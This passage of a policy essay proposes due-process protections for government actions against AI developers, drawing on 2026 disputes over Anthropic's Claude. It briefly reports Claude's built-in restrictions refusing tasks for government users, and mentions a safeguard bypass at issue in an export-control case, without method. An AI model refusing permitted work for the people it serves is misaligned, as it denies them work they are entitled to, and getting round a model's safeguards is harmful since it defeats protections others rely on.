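Before imposing a penalty, the agency would send the company its tentative finding and the unclassified evidence for it. The company would reply in writing, and the agency would have to answer the reply in its final decision.

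American courts already require much of this in some national security cases. In August, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Chinese laser-sensor maker in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), holding that the government can postpone notice only if it shows a specific reason why a warning would do harm. Judge Garcia contrasted the case with an older one in which officials seized a yacht without warning because someone could have sailed it away. Hesai had already been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies once, so it would have learned little from a warning. Anthropic was in a similar position, because Hegseth had threatened it with the designation three days beforehand.

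In September, another panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted weaker protections for Anthropic, holding that prompt notice after the exclusion and a fair opportunity to contest it were enough. The 2018 law lets the government exclude a company before notifying it only in "urgent" cases. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the judges listed the meaning of "urgent" among the difficult questions in the case. TechNet points out that the Pentagon called the risk urgent while ordering Anthropic to keep supplying the product for six months.

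Notice has broad support, and the trade associations argue for it directly. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) backed early relief for Anthropic. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials later supported the company's petition, which included a due process claim. They may not favor every protection described here.

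### Neutral fact-finding

Some disputes depend on technical questions that negotiators and judges are poorly equipped to answer, such as whether a supplier can alter an installed model or whether a particular way of bypassing a model's safeguards gives hackers anything new. A small panel of outside engineers with security clearances could often answer such questions within days. The government and the company would each choose members from a standing list, and the members would disclose any recent work for AI companies. The panel would report only on the facts, and officials would decide how much risk to accept.

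If some evidence was secret, the panel would see all of it and write a version the company could act on. Britain does something similar in certain immigration and terrorism cases, where a cleared lawyer sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected but generally cannot discuss the case with them after seeing it. An engineer could work under the same restriction, provided the company explained its systems beforehand.

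Such a panel could not decide questions of trust. The D.C. Circuit majority relied partly on the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Engineers could measure how often this happens, but they have no special authority on how many refusals a military should tolerate.

### A scale of remedies

The agency would start with the mildest measure that deals with the problem and give written reasons for going further:

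1. Let the contract expire, or reopen it to competing bids.
2. End the contract early, with an exit period.
3. Use clauses in other contractors' agreements to keep the product out of named systems.
4. Suspend or debar the company after a formal process.
5. Designate the company a supply-chain risk, on evidence of sabotage or hidden tampering.

Rosen notes that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids. Judge Lin (2026) left those options open in her preliminary order of March 26, which did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers. Federal rules forbid agencies to use debarment as a punishment, and Congress could extend that limit to supply-chain designations.

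Both supply-chain laws already require officials to rule out milder measures, but Hegseth did so with a bare statement. A stricter law would keep a designation from taking effect until the agency had compared the options in writing. The September ruling may have made officials more tempted to use the designation. CCIA, one of the trade groups that joined TechNet's brief, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

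### Criteria and time limits for release decisions

The government would publish what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict, who decides and how long the decision may take. It could still keep its test questions secret.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example of what could happen without public rules. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the Democrats. The center, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Support for clear criteria crosses party lines, though. Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked what standard Commerce had applied in June, and Anthropic wants rules that bind all frontier developers equally.

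Under ARI's plan for 72-hour emergency orders, an order that officials took to court would stay in force while the judge considered it, but would lapse if the judge didn't rule within a fixed period. Delay in court could therefore end the government's order, whereas under present law it mostly hurts the company.

### Court review and reports to Congress

Anthropic won a preliminary order in San Francisco 17 days after it sued, but in Washington it waited 200 days for a ruling and lost. MeriTalk reports that the Washington judges had refused in April to step in during "an active military conflict". Congress could set a deadline for such rulings, but making judges less deferential during a war would be much harder.

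Export controls are even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts no matter which law officials use to restrict a model, which would cover export controls.

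The agency would also have to report to Congress within days, setting out its evidence, the milder measures it had considered and how long it expected the restriction to last. The intelligence committees could receive the secret parts. The center suggests that Congress might also have the power to override a restriction. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, an override that binds the executive branch needs the approval of both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to defeat a veto, so it would seldom succeed against a determined president. Congress's budget powers and public hearings would probably put more pressure on officials.

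### What companies would owe in return

A company would promise not to withdraw a model from an operation already under way. If it believed a use was illegal, it would complain to the agency's inspector general or to Congress and keep the service running until the exit period ended. The promise matters most for a company that runs its models on its own cloud, because it can shut off access. The promise would be hard on engineers who objected to a particular war, so the contract should allow employees to move to other work.

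The company would also give notice, perhaps 90 days, before tightening its usage policy or delivering a model trained to refuse more requests. Urgent security fixes would be exempt. The notice would give the military time to test the new model or arrange to keep the old one.

To disclose honestly, a company would tell the customer what it knows about a model's weaknesses, including the kinds of requests it has trained the model to refuse and the results of tests on work similar to the customer's. A developer cannot predict every refusal, but officials who had seen this information would have less reason to treat an unexpected one as sabotage.

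Finally, the company would offer the same terms whichever party governs. If it tightened its limits after an election, officials could reasonably suspect it of using its product to oppose them politically. Anthropic has a good record here because its two exclusions applied to military work under both President Biden and President Trump. A company could prove its consistency by giving congressional committees dated copies of its government terms and every later change. The duty to offer the same terms would cover only contracts, so executives could still criticize an administration.

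### The two cases of 2026

The table gives the likely effect of each protection if it had been in force.

| Protection | February 27 designation | June 12 export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer separate from regulator | Delay; a different result only if an outside body had to agree | Little effect, since Commerce was not the main buyer |
| Notice and reply | Delay, which might have allowed a deal | A narrower order, or a short delay |
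| Neutral fact-finding | One false claim removed, the question of trust left open | Probably a different result |
| Scale of remedies | A different result: exclusion without the label | A different result: a repair or a narrower limit first |
| Published criteria and time limits | Not relevant | Probably a different result within days |
| Court review | Stopped the broadest measures; failed against the 2018-law determination | Failed, because the controls ended before any ruling |
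| Report to Congress | Failed | Probably would have failed |

A scale of remedies would have made the biggest difference in February. The Pentagon could still have removed Claude from its systems, but only through its own contracts and without affecting Anthropic's other customers.

Notice alone would probably not have changed Hegseth's mind. He ended his post with "This decision is final", and the government's lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that there was "no doubt" of his commitment to it. Anthropic's reply might only have led the Pentagon to write a better memorandum, as its lawyers changed their argument after the claim about installed models failed. But on March 4 Michael thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and a 30-day notice period would have kept them talking until the end of the month. Michael wrote his assessment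 only one working day after Hegseth's post, whereas in a 2022 immigration case the Supreme Court regarded six weeks as enough time for an agency to reconsider a decision in good faith.

Reporting to Congress had already failed. Hegseth sent six identical letters that lacked the required discussion of milder measures, and the committees did not ask for more. The procedures for agencies would not have bound Trump either. Only a court stopped agencies from acting on his post. Congress could forbid agencies to act on such an announcement before a formal decision.

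A binding promise not to withdraw would have eased much of Michael's fear of losing Claude in the middle of an operation. But it would not have given the Pentagon the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, so the contract would probably still have ended.

The June letter depended more on facts that experts could check. Because June 12 was a Friday, a 72-hour order would have given CAISI the weekend to try Amazon's method on competing models, which Anthropic said could do the same things. If the published standard had been based on how much the bypass added to existing tools, the government would have had little evidence to show a judge on Monday. The government could also have first asked for a better filter, which eventually ended the dispute.

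That result depends on the bypass being the real reason. If officials were more worried about suspected Chinese access, or wanted time to repair the government's own systems, a finding about the bypass would not have satisfied them. The protections would at least have required officials to give those reasons to a court, in secret if necessary, and a judge might well have accepted the reasons.

### How other fields handle secret evidence

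Foreign investment review is a good test of whether such procedures can work, because it also relies on intelligence and can make a company lose a large deal. A committee led by the Treasury examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The director of national intelligence analyzes the threat but has no vote, which keeps the analysis separate from the decision. The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Many deals go ahead after the buyer accepts conditions, such as keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data.

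In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. Ralls still gave up the wind farms under a settlement. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has continued to review hundreds of filings a year since the ruling, which is strong evidence that this duty does not seriously impair national security work.

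The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies shows how secrecy can weaken a right of reply. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the drone maker DJI had received a report containing one of the Pentagon's main findings, with the entire explanation blacked out. The judge received the full version privately but decided the case on the public record alone. The D.C. Circuit held that this record did not support the finding and sent the case back. DJI lost its due process claim because it had argued only that the label broadly shut it out of its business, and it was still the market leader. By then the Pentagon had put both DJI and Hesai on a new list. A company can therefore win in court and remain under the same penalty, which is a good reason to work harder to get the facts right before the decision.

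Emergency restrictions on AI models could follow a procedure like the one for security clearances. The government can suspend a contractor employee's access immediately, but must then give written reasons and allow a hearing before it revokes the clearance. Courts rarely question the final judgment about risk. For an AI model, the government could issue an immediate but temporary order, with a hearing within days. The hearing has to come quickly because a company whose main product is offline for six months may lose its customers even if it wins.

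These fields also show that politics can still affect decisions when the procedure is good. In January 2025 President Biden blocked a Japanese company's purchase of US Steel after the investment committee failed to agree. President Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal that June, with a golden share for the government.

### Large firms and capture

Large firms can use dispute procedures better than small firms can. Anthropic could fight in two courts at once, which a startup probably could not do. Simple rules would reduce the gap. A short written reply costs far less than a lawsuit, and a public record of past decisions would give small firms some of the knowledge that large firms get from their lobbyists.

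Vague rules also hurt small firms. TechNet explains that contractors had to ask whether Claude had been used in any of their Pentagon work, including to write code they could no longer trace. Large contractors can pay people to investigate, but a small one may have to give up either the software or the contract, so a narrow and precise order would help small firms most.

Capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, is harder to prevent. Testers and fact-finders need the companies' cooperation, and the best candidates for these jobs often come from those companies or hope to work there. After years of meetings and shared secrets, officials may start to see problems as the company does. ARI would model part of its proposed inspection team on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. But the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors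 had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed in 2023 and did too little to get them fixed.

Rotating examiners between companies would help. So would making senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a company they had inspected, as senior bank examiners already must. ARI also proposes that the government do some examinations itself in every area of risk, even after private auditors take over most of the work, so that it can check the auditors' results. Excluding everyone with industry experience would be a mistake, because the government would then depend on the companies to explain their own models.

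A government can also capture the companies it regulates. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that a government that controls model releases can demand concessions from companies, and that its demands will grow. One administration might ask for protection against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, points to China, where a registration system for AI services turned into licensing. He would rely instead on voluntary testing by CAISI.

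The warning is reasonable, but the government already has such leverage under existing law. Anthropic had voluntarily shared models with CAISI for testing since 2024 and still faced an export-control order with criminal penalties. Congress could limit that leverage by listing the dangers that justify a restriction and barring any condition based on a model's political views. Judges could enforce such a list more easily than a general rule against favoritism, because they would not have to determine an official's real motive.
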